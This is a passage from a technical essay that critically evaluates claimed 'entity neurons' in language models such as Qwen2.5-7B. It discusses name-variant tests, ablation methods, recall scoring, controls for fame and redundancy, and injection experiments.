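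The acronym test is harder to pass. "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" share no words, yet both led to neuron 11955 in layer 2, so the neuron can't be detecting just one fixed string. It might still be detecting two strings, since the model has often seen the acronym next to the full form.

The best evidence against a simple name detector is that the name of Paris in several scripts led to the same neuron, number 231 in layer 1. The Chinese and Cyrillic forms share no tokens with "Paris", so the neuron must respond to something the forms have in common. Training may already have given the tokens for "Paris" and its translations similar vectors, and the neuron may detect the part they share, which would make it a detector for a word's meaning across languages.

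Russian could again help to test whether the neuron tracks the city, because the city is Париж but the Trojan prince Paris is Парис. A neuron that responds to both would be following the English name.

Yona and colleagues report no separate test with descriptions that avoid the name. They also don't report the other half of the contrast set, in which the name stays the same and the entity changes. Their conclusion that the neurons encode "canonical entity identity" therefore goes further than these results. The tests support the view that the neurons detect several names of one entity, like the fourth hypothetical neuron in the table.

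The exact-match criterion also hides how strongly a neuron responds. A neuron can rank first for a misspelling with a much smaller activation than it has for the correct name, provided its activations are steady. It can also respond strongly but narrowly miss first place. Publishing the activation for each variant would distinguish these cases.

The surface-form results are nearly unchanged in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, but they are less clear in other models. In Qwen3-8B, most variants of Obama's name led to neurons that Yona and colleagues describe as closely related, which is a looser standard than being the same neuron. Outside the Qwen family, they report exact-match rates across spelling variants, acronyms and translations of 50% in Llama-3.1-8B, 40% in Mistral-7B, and 30% in both OLMo-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B.

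With ten attempts per probe, the differences between these models may not mean much. All four rates are far above what random selection from hundreds of thousands of neurons would produce. But changing the name leads the search to a different neuron at least half the time, so the top neuron generally can't be the single point where an entity's names converge. The rates also don't predict causal effects. Llama had the most exact matches, yet only 5 of its 40 trusted neurons passed the injection test, compared with 23 of 37 in OLMo.

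### Neurons that two entities share

Yona and colleagues published their full list of neurons, which allows a rough test of the missing case, where the same name refers to a different entity. The result below is an inference from that list, not a finding of theirs.

Only three neurons appear twice in the list, each for two names that end in the same word. The table compares these three pairs of names with the only other pair that shares a last word, and with four pairs of closely related entities whose names end in different words.

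| Entities | Last word | Top neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Troy and Helen of Troy | Same | Layer 2, 17460 for both |
| Madrid and Atlético de Madrid | Same | Layer 2, 10473 for both |
| Japan and Empire of Japan | Same | Layer 1, 7726 for both |
| Mexico and New Mexico | Same | Layer 1, 977; layer 4, 10866 |
| Jesus and Jesus in Islam | Different | Layer 1, 8526; layer 1, 5588 |
| China and Republic of China 1912–1949 | Different | Layer 2, 6806; layer 0, 6408 |
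| New York and New York City | Different | Layer 1, 11260; layer 1, 1139 |
| Rome and Roman Republic | Different | Layer 4, 5848; layer 1, 6083 |

In these eight pairs, sharing a neuron correlates more with having the same last word than with being related, which is what a name detector at the last token would produce. A real connection could also explain some of the sharing, since the Empire of Japan was an earlier form of the same state, Atlético plays in Madrid, and Helen's story is about Troy. But Jesus and "Jesus in Islam" are at least as closely connected, and they have different neurons.

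Mexico and New Mexico are the exception. The top neuron for New Mexico probably depends on more than the word "Mexico", or it would have ranked first for the country too. It is in layer 4, where the model has had more chance to combine the two words. Eight pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the list gives only the top neuron for each entity, so the Mexico neuron may also respond to New Mexico without ranking first.

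The city of Madrid and the club are both among the 131 entities whose neurons passed the ablation test, so reversing the single Madrid neuron evidently harms recall about each of them.

Film titles raise the same problem when they are also ordinary words. *Up*, *Cars* and *Seven* all have neurons that passed the ablation test, but a prompt such as "The purpose of Cars" contains nothing to indicate a film except, perhaps, the capital letter. The search may have found a neuron for the word "cars", and reversing that neuron would still make a question about the director of *Cars* harder to answer. An experimenter can check by recording the neuron's activation on sentences about traffic.

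These cases are evidence for name detection, while the result for Paris is evidence against it, because the scripts share no tokens. The same search could find a word detector for *Cars* and something closer to an identity neuron for Paris. We can't tell from the list what neuron 10941 is, because Barack is the only Obama among the 200 entities. But the seven American presidents on the list have seven different top neurons, which makes it less likely that the search is picking out pure category detectors.

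### How early a model separates two bearers of one name

A neuron can distinguish the two Georgias only if the residual stream it reads already contains the difference. Sakata and colleagues measured when such differences appear in whole residual-stream vectors in five models: GPT-2, Llama-2 at two sizes, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. They recorded the vector at the last token of each name in 164,516 English sentences that mention 7,877 entities.

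They score the difficulty of a name in two ways. Ambiguity is the entropy of what the name refers to:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the name's uses that refer to entity $i$. In their data, "Ohio" refers 198 times to the state and 12 times to the river, which gives about 0.3 bits. "Oxford" refers 26 times to the city, 13 times to the university, and 6 times each to a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency, which gives about 1.7 bits.

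Variability applies to entities with several names. For each pair of names, Sakata and colleagues count the single-character edits that turn one into the other and divide by the length of the longer name, then average the results over all pairs. "Emmy" and "Emmys" differ by one edit in five characters, or 0.2. The basketball team Saski Baskonia, which was also known as Taugrés, scores above 0.8.

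Sakata and colleagues cluster mentions by averaging the vectors for each entity and assigning every mention to the nearest average. Purity is the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common entity, so it falls when different entities are grouped together. Inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions assigned to its own cluster, so it falls when one entity is scattered across clusters. The harmonic mean of the two is an F1 score, and the area under the curve of F1 against difficulty gives one number per layer, with a maximum of 1.

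The best layers scored 0.8 to 0.9 on ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 on variable names. In Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8, and the score for variable names rose from 0.30 to 0.81. The two Georgias are mixed together at layer 0 and clearly separated by layer 8.

Separation peaks about a fifth of the way through the models that Sakata and colleagues studied, which corresponds to layer 5 or 6 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28. Almost all the top neurons are in layers 0 to 5, and the Georgia neuron is in layer 1. If separation peaks at a similar depth in Qwen, a neuron that early may be active before the model has finished working out which Georgia the text is about. That would be a problem for the strongest claims about entity cells.

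The study also shows why easy names make a poor test. Over the whole dataset, with vectors reduced to 20 dimensions, Llama-2 7B had an F1 of 0.91, while FastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, reached 0.85. Most names in ordinary text have one usual bearer, so a method that uses only the name does nearly as well as a language model. The gap is larger for ambiguous and variable names, so an evaluation of an entity neuron should concentrate on those.

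Models have difficulty with entities that go by several names. When an organisation's names resembled one another, Llama-2 7B gave its most common answer to questions such as where or when the organisation was founded 71% of the time across those names. When the names were very different, the figure was 39%. Each group had only 20 organisations, and rare aliases may account for part of the difference. Still, the model does not always treat two names as referring to the same entity, so when an entity neuron does not respond to an alias, the model itself may have failed to connect that alias to the entity.

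Sakata and colleagues tested only English, so their results don't bear on the cross-script finding for Paris. They also warn that data can't reveal a confusion between two entities if one of them is missing. A contrast set for Barack Obama that leaves out Michelle Obama therefore can't show whether the neuron confuses the two.

### Recognition as a rival explanation

Fame is harder to hold constant than a name or a category, because a model has internal signals for whether it recognises an entity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found such signals in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and later in Llama 3.1 8B.

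They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model for facts about each. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many directions, only a few of which are active on any input.

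For each direction, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown entities. To find signals that held across all four entity types, they scored each direction by its weakest separation on any type and took the highest scorer, excluding directions active on more than 2% of random tokens. The "known" direction responds to Michael Jordan, LeBron James and "12 Angry Men". The "unknown" direction responds to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

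Steering shows that later computation depends on these directions. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities of each type, adding a multiple of a direction at the entity's last token and the tokens that close the question. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse to answer almost every time. It also made the model refuse to give LeBron James's birthplace. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented a date of birth for a fictitious player, Wilson Brown. They compared both directions with ten random ones from the same autoencoder.

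These interventions were around twice the length of the residual stream vector, so they may push the model into states it rarely reaches. But removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights, which doesn't depend on such a large intervention, also greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model.

The effect on attention is the most important result for an entity neuron. Adding the "unknown" direction at the name reduced attention to the name from later heads, including those that extract attributes, even when the entity was known. Adding the "known" direction increased this attention. Removing a neuron that contributes only to recognition could therefore reduce factual recall, even though the neuron carries no information about who the entity is.

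Recognition alone is unlikely to explain why neuron 10941 ranked first for Obama, since a neuron that responds to any recognized entity should have ranked first for many of the 200 popular entities. Recognition could still account for part of the neuron's activity or part of the effect of removing it.

Fame also affects how fully a name is encoded. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a short prompt that makes a model write out an entity's name from only the vector at the name's last token. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. One of them, Phi-2, reproduced only 9% of arbitrary three-token sequences. How often a name occurs in training text affected reproduction more than how many tokens it has.

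The vector at the position where experimenters look for an entity's identity also encodes much of the entity's name, and it encodes more of the name when the name is famous. An obscure name used as a control differs from "Obama" in whom it refers to, whether the model recognises it, and how completely the vector encodes it.

To control for fame, experimenters can compare Obama with people the model knows about equally well. They can match candidates on how often their names occur in a training corpus, as counted by Morand and colleagues, and on how many questions about them the model answers correctly, as Ferrando and colleagues did. The two measures can give different results because a well-known country can have a rare name, such as "Sakartvelo", and a name can be frequent partly because it has another meaning, as "Georgia" is also a US state.

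Misspellings are a more direct test of whether the neuron simply follows recognition. If "Barack Obamma" activates a recognition direction for unknown entities but leaves neuron 10941 at its usual level, it doesn't. If both change together, the experimenter still has to separate the neuron's activity from recognition.

### Attributing activity when properties go together

In natural text, an entity's identity, name, category and fame never separate completely, and some neurons will respond to more than one of them. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with freely moving animals. A mouse neuron may appear to respond to an object when it actually responds to the object's location. *INTENSE* (Pospelov, Ivashkina et al., 2026) describes a procedure for deciding which of several related variables a neuron responds to.

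The procedure uses mutual information, $I(A;X)$, which measures in bits how much the neuron's activity $A$ reveals about a variable $X$. To test whether $X$ matters in its own right, it calculates the conditional mutual information $I(A;X\mid Y)$: how much the activity reveals about $X$ once a related variable $Y$ is known. The residual fraction is

$$r_X = \frac{I(A;X\mid Y)}{I(A;X)}$$

When two variables carry overlapping information about the neuron, INTENSE keeps both if each has a residual fraction of at least 0.1. If only one variable's fraction is below 0.1, it drops that variable. If both are below 0.1, it drops the one with less mutual information.

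Here is how this would work for Georgia, with invented counts for 400 texts:

| | Contains "Georgia" | Uses other words |
|---|---|---|
| About the country | 90 | 10 |
| About something else | 30 | 270 |

Suppose the neuron is active exactly when the text contains "Georgia". Its activity gives 0.41 of a possible 0.81 bits of information about whether the text is about the country, because the name and the country usually go together. Once the experimenter knows whether the name is present, the activity gives no further information about the country, so the entity's residual fraction is 0. The activity gives 0.88 bits about the name, and 0.47 of them remain once the experimenter knows whether the text is about the country. The name's residual fraction is therefore 0.53, so INTENSE would attribute the activity to the name.

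If the neuron instead tracked the country perfectly, the entity would have a residual fraction of 0.49 and the name would have 0. This distinction is possible only because the name and country variables differ in 40 texts. Without those texts the two variables would be identical, both residual fractions would be 0, and small estimation errors would determine which variable survived.

Pospelov and colleagues applied INTENSE to recordings from the hippocampus of 16 mice, with 17 behavioural variables such as position, speed and contact with objects. At first, 1,480 neurons appeared to respond to two or more variables. After the attribution, 868 did, 41.4% fewer.

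Most of that reduction came from rules fixed in advance and from checking whether a neuron's preferred location lay inside a zone such as a corner. For example, when a neuron responded to both "freezing" and "rest", the rule was to keep only freezing, since a freezing mouse is always at rest. Conditional mutual information was used to decide only 260 pairs of variables, and both responses were kept in 92.7% of them. Fixed rules like these could help with nested categories, such as presidents and politicians, but they would be unsuitable for choosing between a name and its bearer, because setting the rule would require assuming the answer.

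In simulations matched to the mouse data, the procedure still attributed two or more responses to 4.5% of the neurons that had only one true response. It also compares variables two at a time and can only account for those the experimenter measured. For an entity neuron, the unmeasured variables might include the language of the text, the position of the name in the sentence or the kind of document. These are easier to test in a language model than in mice, because researchers can write new texts that change any suspected variable on its own.

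## Removing the neuron and measuring what is lost

To find out whether the model would answer questions about Obama worse without neuron 10941, an experimenter has to change the neuron's activation while the model answers and measure which answers suffer. Recording the neuron on more texts would show only what it responds to. Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation by −3. This does more than remove the neuron, which affects what their result can show.

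### Four ways to change an activation

A neuron with activation $a$ and output vector $v$ adds $av$ to the residual stream. If the experimenter changes the activation to $a'$, the residual stream changes by

$$\Delta = (a' - a)\,v$$

Ablation methods differ in the value they use for $a'$. The table compares three of them to negative scaling, using a neuron whose activation is 5 at the end of "Barack Obama" and averages 0.2 on ordinary text (both numbers are invented).

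| Method | New activation | Change to the residual stream | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | $-5v$ | Whether the answer depends on the neuron's contribution |
| Mean ablation | 0.2 | $-4.8v$ | Whether the answer depends on how far the neuron is from its usual level |
| Resampled ablation | Its value on a random other text, say 0.4 | $-4.6v$ | Whether the answer depends on the neuron having a value that fits this text |
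| Negative scaling by −3 | −15 | $-20v$ | Whether a large push against the neuron's normal contribution can change the answer |

Zero ablation is the most direct test of whether the model needs the neuron, but it can mislead if the neuron is active on almost every text. Suppose the Obama neuron's activation averaged 4.8 across all text and rose to 5 for Obama. Setting it to zero would remove a constant that later layers may rely on for any topic. Mean ablation would set it to 4.8 instead, which would change the residual stream by only $0.2v$ on text about Obama, the part that distinguishes him.

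The mean is also a flawed replacement, because the neuron may never take that value. If a neuron is at 0 on most texts and at 20 on a few, its mean lies in between, at a value the later layers never received in training. Resampling avoids this by using only values from real texts, but the experimenter has to repeat it with many texts because any one of them might mention Obama.

Mean ablation isn't always less damaging than zero ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting units in image classifiers to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero. Reporting results from both methods is safest.

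Negative scaling reverses the neuron's contribution instead of removing it. Multiplying the activation $a$ by $\alpha$ changes the residual stream by $(\alpha - 1)av$. At $\alpha = 0$ the change is $-av$, which removes the contribution. At $\alpha = -3$ the change is $-4av$, so a neuron that used to add $5v$ now adds $-15v$.

Scaling a neuron's activation by a negative number can make the neuron look indispensable when it isn't. Suppose four neurons each add $5v$ at Obama's name, for a total of $20v$. Setting one of them to zero leaves $15v$, which might be enough for later layers to identify him. Scaling the same neuron by −3 leaves $15v - 15v = 0$, because its output now cancels that of the other three. The model would then fail to identify Obama, even though it could have identified him with any one of the four neurons set to zero.

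A drop in recall under negative scaling shows that the neuron has influence. Showing necessity, meaning that the model needs the neuron's normal contribution, requires zero, mean or resampled ablation. Negative scaling can still help find neurons worth studying, because if later layers can make up for a missing contribution, a stronger intervention is more likely to have a visible effect.

But a large change to the activation can also have effects unrelated to the neuron's normal role. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post, describes a neuron that makes continuations about entities slightly more likely relative to generic words, but only while its activation stays within a narrow range. Large changes in either direction reduced this effect. A simple check for the Obama neuron would be to scale its activation by 5 as well as by −3. These change the residual stream by $20v$ in opposite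 directions. If recall falls about equally both times, the size of the change is a more likely cause than the reversal of Obama's signal.

### The amnesia test

Yona and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 1, the neuron's normal state, to −3 in 20 steps, scaling the neuron at every token position. Their recall score compares the log-probability of the correct answer with its average log-probability when a few unfamiliar names replace the entity's name. They describe the score in words, and a natural way to write it is

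$$R(\alpha) = \frac{\log p_{\alpha} - \log p_{\text{unknown}}}{\log p_{\text{normal}} - \log p_{\text{unknown}}}$$

A score of 1 means normal recall, and 0 means the model does no better than it would for a stranger. At $\alpha = -3$, Obama's score fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while Trump's fell from 1.0 to 0.996.

If the model normally gave "Michelle" a probability of 60% as the name of Obama's wife, and 0.1% when an unfamiliar name replaced his, a score of 0.123 would correspond to a probability of about 0.2%, and a score of 0.996 to about 58%. Because the scale is logarithmic, a score of 0.5 would correspond to 2.4%, not the 30% it would on a linear scale.

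The score is less reliable when the answer is easy to guess. Suppose the model gives "Democratic" a probability of 60% when asked for Obama's party and 40% when asked for the party of an unfamiliar name. A drop from 60% to 50% is then enough to lower the score to 0.55. Experimenters should therefore report the raw probabilities too, or leave out questions where the model already gives the answer a high probability for unfamiliar names.

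Yona and colleagues present the Obama result as evidence of causal necessity, but they don't report a score for zero ablation. If recall fell in a straight line as $\alpha$ decreased, the score at zero would be 0.78, but the decline may not be linear, so the true score could be close to 1 or much lower. They probably already measured this score or one very close to it, because 20 evenly spaced steps between 1 and −3 include a setting of either exactly 0 or about −0.05. Publishing that score would test whether the neuron is necessary for recall, whereas the current result shows only that it influences recall.

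The Trump result is also a weaker control than it seems. Scaling multiplies the existing activation, so it does very little where the neuron is almost inactive. If the neuron is at 0.1 on Trump's name, scaling by −3 changes the residual stream there by only $0.4v$, compared with $20v$ at Obama's name. Recall about Trump may have survived because the intervention barely changed the residual stream on text about him. An experimenter could have predicted that small change by recording the neuron's activation.

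A stricter control would subtract the full $20v$ at Trump's name. If recall about Trump then collapses too, subtracting that much of $v$ disrupts recall about anyone, and the loss for Obama is poor evidence that the vector carries information about him in particular. The original result would still be useful in practice because it shows that a simple intervention can suppress recall about Obama without suppressing recall about Trump.

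### How many candidates pass

Yona and colleagues used the same criterion to filter all 200 candidates in Qwen2.5-7B. A neuron passed if suppressing it caused a substantial loss for its own entity without making the model's output collapse. They don't state the cut-offs. Their automated checks also included whether the neuron was in an early layer, so passing doesn't depend only on the effects of ablation.

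The 131 neurons that passed were for 26 of the 48 people, 56 of the 82 locations, 4 of the 6 organisations and 45 of the 64 remaining entities, which are mostly films and series. Whether a neuron passed depended more on its layer than on its entity's category. In the published list, all the neurons that passed were among the 182 candidates in layers 1 to 5. None of the 16 candidates in layer 0 passed, and neither did the two in layers 22 and 27. The requirement to be in an early layer may explain the two late failures. It is less clear why no layer 0 candidates passed, since the top neuron for London in Qwen3-8B is in layer 0 and suppressing it greatly reduced recall.

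| Model | Candidates that passed, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 123 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 |

Outside the Qwen family, at most a fifth of the candidates passed. If the filter had the same early-layer requirement in every model, it would have excluded more candidates from these models because their candidates were in deeper layers, so the filter might explain part of the gap.

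We also can't tell how many neurons would pass the filter by chance, because Yona and colleagues don't report ablating random neurons. If 30 of 200 random neurons from the same layers passed, the counts for the last four models would mean very little, though 131 would still be far above chance.

In the published example for OLMo, suppressing the target's neuron also lowered recall about the control entity. Yona and colleagues suggest that OLMo's neurons may be less selective or take part in retrieval differently. This is odd because OLMo had the best injection results outside the Qwen family, so good injection results don't guarantee a clean result from suppression.

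For Qwen3-8B, 42 entities passed a stricter filter, which also required the model to answer an ordinary question about the entity correctly. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy in that model, so Yona and colleagues show London and Paris, which separated more cleanly. Because they chose that pair for its result, it illustrates the effect but is weak evidence of how often the effect occurs.

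### Zero ablation in BERT

Researchers have used zero ablation to study factual recall since at least 2021, when Dai and colleagues applied it to the knowledge neurons they had found in BERT. Setting the roughly four neurons for a fact to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average. This is a relative change, so a probability of 50% would fall to about 35%. Doubling the activations raised the probability by 31.17%.

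For comparison, they tested the neurons with the highest activations. Setting those to zero lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%. Even a neuron among the most active in the model can make almost no difference to the answer. This is a good reason to ablate a candidate found by its activation, as the Obama neuron was.

Part of the effect Dai and colleagues found follows from how they selected neurons, since attribution selects neurons whose removal should hurt performance. Attribution doesn't guarantee that removal will have this effect, as Balogh's result in GPT-2 Small showed. Yona and colleagues chose their candidates without looking at any answers, so their ablation was a more independent test.

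Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations. For each relation, they zeroed the output vectors of the 20 neurons that recurred most often among its facts, which has the same effect as zero ablation on every text. They measured perplexity, which rises when the model gives the correct text a lower probability. Erasing places of birth raised perplexity by 106.6% on that relation and by 1.1% on the others. Erasing work locations was less specific, raising perplexity by 141.2% on that relation and by 10.1% on the others.

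### Selective units and important units

It is tempting to assume that a neuron which responds to only one thing must be important. Morcos and colleagues tested this in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for the CIFAR-10 collection of photographs, and a 50-layer network for the much larger ImageNet collection. For each unit, they found the class of image with the highest average activation, $\mu_{\max}$, and the average activation over all the other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$. They defined selectivity as

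$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

A unit that averages 9 on pictures of dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Morcos and colleagues then measured how much the network's overall error rose when they set a unit to zero. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the error less. On ImageNet, removing selective units raised the error no more than removing unselective ones.

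Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that these results depend on averaging over all classes. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls reduced accuracy for waterfalls by 50%. When they measured a unit's importance by the largest loss in accuracy for any single class, more selective units did tend to matter more.

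Testing an entity neuron requires this second kind of measurement, because a score averaged over thousands of questions about other people would hide even a total loss of what the model knows about Obama. Each neuron still has to be tested despite the correlation that Zhou and colleagues found. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes that correlation as relatively weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22, and reports that some highly selective units were critical for one class while many were unimportant.

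Other researchers have trained networks with a penalty on selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that this work showed networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it can sometimes impair them. These results don't show whether an existing network uses its selective neurons. Even if Qwen2.5-7B could have learned to recall facts about Obama without a neuron like number 10941, it might still depend on that neuron.

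### Controls and a difference-in-differences calculation

To interpret a loss of recall about Barack Obama, the experimenter needs to know what else the model does worse after the neuron is removed. The controls should include Michelle Obama, questions that describe Barack Obama without naming him, another president such as Bill Clinton, and ordinary text that mentions none of these people. Higher perplexity on the ordinary text would suggest general damage to the model.

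A random neuron is a useful comparison only if removing it changes the residual stream about as much as removing the entity neuron does. Most neurons are nearly inactive on any given text, so setting one to zero usually does almost nothing. The length of a neuron's contribution is $|a|$ times the length of $v$. If the Obama neuron has an activation of 5 and an output vector of length 1.2, its contribution has length 6. The experimenter should either find other neurons in the same layer with contributions of about that length, or change a less active neuron's activation enough to shift the residual stream by 6.

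The questions should also cover many relations. When Yona and colleagues checked the 200 candidates, they used two questions per entity, which is too few to distinguish an access point from a neuron that affects only one or two facts. Ten relations with ten wordings each would give 100 questions per entity. The table shows invented percentages of correct answers for such a test.

| Questions about | Normal model | Candidate set to zero | Matched random neuron set to zero |
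|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama, by name | 90 | 52 | 86 |
| Michelle Obama | 80 | 70 | 77 |
| Bill Clinton | 88 | 85 | 85 |
| Barack Obama, by description | 70 | 66 | 67 |

Removing the candidate costs 38 points on questions that name Barack Obama, but not all of this is specific to him. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the loss for a control entity, then subtracts the same difference for the random neuron. With Clinton as the control, this gives

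$$(38 - 3) - (4 - 3) = 34$$

With Michelle Obama as the control, it gives

$$(38 - 10) - (4 - 3) = 27$$

These two results differ by 7 points because the loss is 7 points larger for Michelle Obama than for Clinton, which may be due to the surname she shares with Barack Obama. If the neuron detected only the word "Obama", the loss should be about the same for both Obamas, and the second result would be close to zero.

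In the last row, removing the candidate neuron lowers the score on questions that describe Barack Obama by 4 points, compared with 3 for the random neuron, so in this example the model hardly uses the candidate unless the question contains his name. Like a low activation on descriptions, this result would fit either a detector for his full name or an access point that is too early in the model to respond to descriptions.

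One random neuron isn't enough, since it might be unusually important or unimportant. With 99, the experimenter can rank the candidate's result among theirs. If the candidate were interchangeable with the random neurons, it would come first only one time in a hundred. The experimenter should also resample whole relations when estimating the uncertainty, because ten wordings of the question about Obama's wife aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

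Percentages can mislead when the entities start from different levels. A model that answers every question about Clinton correctly and very confidently can lose a lot of probability on the correct answers before it gets one wrong. Repeating the calculation with log-probabilities would show this loss.

### When removal changes nothing

Sixty-nine of the candidates in Qwen2.5-7B failed the filter, including those for China, California and George Washington. The model can answer questions about these entities, so some part of it must represent them. The search may have picked neurons that only correlate with the names. But a neuron can also take part in recall even if removing it doesn't change the model's answers.

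Later layers can compensate for the loss of a neuron. Hu and colleagues noted that this happens to varying degrees when experimenters ablate attention heads. To detect it, an experimenter runs the model normally on the question and saves the outputs of the later components. They then run it again with the neuron set to zero, but replace some of those components' outputs with the saved ones so that they cannot react to the change.

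Freezing all the later layers in this way would be a mistake for an early neuron. The neuron's signal can get from Obama's name to the end of the question only through attention in those layers, so freezing them all would make the measured effect of changing the neuron at the name exactly zero, however important the neuron was.

The experimenter therefore has to freeze the components that compensate, but not those that read the neuron's signal. Suppose the reading components normally add 6 to the logit of "Michelle", the score that the model converts into a probability, and the compensating components add 1, for a total of 7. With the neuron set to zero, the reading components add only 4, but the compensating components now add 2.5. The total is 6.5, so the neuron seems to contribute only 0.5. Freezing the compensating components at 1 lowers the total to 5, which shows the full loss of 2.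 Freezing the reading components as well would return the total to 7 and hide the loss.

A component probably compensates if its contribution to the correct answer rises after the ablation. Picking components on this basis and then freezing them will almost always increase the measured loss, even if the ablated neuron is irrelevant. The experimenter should choose the components on one set of questions, measure the loss on another, and do the same for random neurons.

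Other neurons may also duplicate the candidate's function, which can hide its role even if no later layer compensates for its removal. Ablating the neurons together can reveal this. Suppose the model gets 90% of questions about an entity right, 89% without neuron A, 88% without neuron B and 40% without both. The separate losses add up to 3 points, but the joint loss is 50, which suggests that either neuron can largely make up for the loss of the other. If later computation used neither of them, removing both should leave accuracy close to 90%.

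*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study of image networks in which removing units one at a time showed no benefit from selectivity, but removing many together suggested there was one. The paper concludes that redundancy can make ablations of single units misleading.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, looked for such redundancy in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B. They call several groups of neurons "degenerate knowledge neurons" if each group can express the same fact without the others. To find these groups, they started with the knowledge neurons for a fact and defined a distance between them that is short when the connecting weights are strong. They gradually raised a distance threshold, joining neurons closer than the threshold into clusters. They kept the clusters that persisted over a wide range of thresholds and also gave the answer a high probability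 when active.

They then suppressed every possible combination of groups. In GPT-2, suppressing some but not all of a fact's groups lowered the probability of the answer by 9.32% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60%. For facts with four groups, the figures were 12% and 92%. An experimenter who tested only one group could easily have concluded that it was unimportant.

This pattern partly results from the selection, because Chen and colleagues kept only groups that could support the answer. Suppressing all the groups also removes more neurons than suppressing some of them. Still, most of the loss came when the last group was suppressed, as we would expect if any remaining group can support the answer. When they grouped the neurons with K-means, a standard clustering method, the difference between partial and full suppression was much smaller (34.42% versus 38.86%).

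An experimenter could use the same approach on the 69 failures. For China, they could start with the neurons that rank just below the top one for stability, and add any whose activations closely follow the candidate's across many texts. They could then set these neurons to zero one after another, measuring recall about China and about control countries at each step. Zhou and colleagues did something similar for image classes, each time removing the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on the class. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28% and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

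Zhou and colleagues picked units by how much damage removing them caused, so random units were a weak comparison. For the China neurons, the experimenter should fix the order of removal in advance and compare them with equally large random sets whose contributions are of similar size. Removing enough neurons will damage any answer, so a loss from removing several together is evidence of redundancy only if recall about China falls well before recall about Japan or India.

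## Inserting the neuron's signal where the entity is absent

Removing neuron 10941 tests whether the model needs it to answer questions about Barack Obama, while injection tests whether the neuron's signal lets the model answer them when the text doesn't name him. Yona and colleagues replaced each entity's name with the letter X and set the entity's top neuron to a high value at that position. Qwen2.5-7B then answered most of the questions it could answer with the name present. But they used whichever injection strength worked best for each entity, so the success rate is probably too high.

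### The procedure

Suppose the question is "In what city was Barack Obama born?" Yona and colleagues first run the model on the full question and record the probability of the right answer. They then run it on "In what city was X born?" as a baseline, because the question no longer identifies the person.

In the next run they intervene at the position of X, in the candidate neuron's layer. They start by setting this position to an average-entity state, the average of the layer's values over many entities. To the later layers, X should then resemble the name of something, but of nothing in particular. Finally, they overwrite the candidate neuron. If $m$ is its average activation over entities and $a_E$ is its activation for Obama, the new value is

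$$a' = m + \alpha\,(a_E - m)$$

At a scale of $\alpha = 1$, the neuron has its usual value for Obama. Larger scales exaggerate the difference between Obama and the average entity. If the neuron's activation is 5 for Obama and 0.2 on average (invented numbers again), a scale of 8 sets it to 38.6 and a scale of 200 sets it to 960.2. Yona and colleagues tried scales of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 200.

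The paper's text and pseudocode describe the average state differently. The text describes replacing the "full hidden vector" at X, which could mean the residual stream, while the pseudocode replaces the MLP layer's activations. The pseudocode is probably right, because the next step overwrites single neurons in the same vector, and the residual stream has only 3,584 entries, so it has no entry 10941.

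The test is harder if the average replaces the MLP activations, because the letter X and everything the earlier layers computed at its position remain in the residual stream and can counteract the injected signal. Replacing the residual stream itself would erase that information. Anyone repeating the experiment should check in the code which vector the average replaces, or run both versions.

Both versions rely on the average state as well as the neuron, so the experiment can show only that one neuron is enough to pick out Obama once X already looks like an entity. To test whether the neuron is enough on its own, an experimenter would have to inject its signal at X and change nothing else.

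### Results in Qwen2.5-7B

Yona and colleagues ran the test on the 131 entities whose neurons had passed the ablation filter, with two questions for each. They counted an answer as correct if the first token of any accepted answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens. The model answered 109 of the 262 questions correctly when the name was present. The table gives the results for those 109 questions after X replaced the name.

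| State at the position of X | Correct answers out of 109 |
|---|---|
| Average entity | 2 (1.8%) |
| Average entity, plus the right neuron | 69 (63.3%) |
| Average entity, plus another entity's neuron | 2 (1.8%) |

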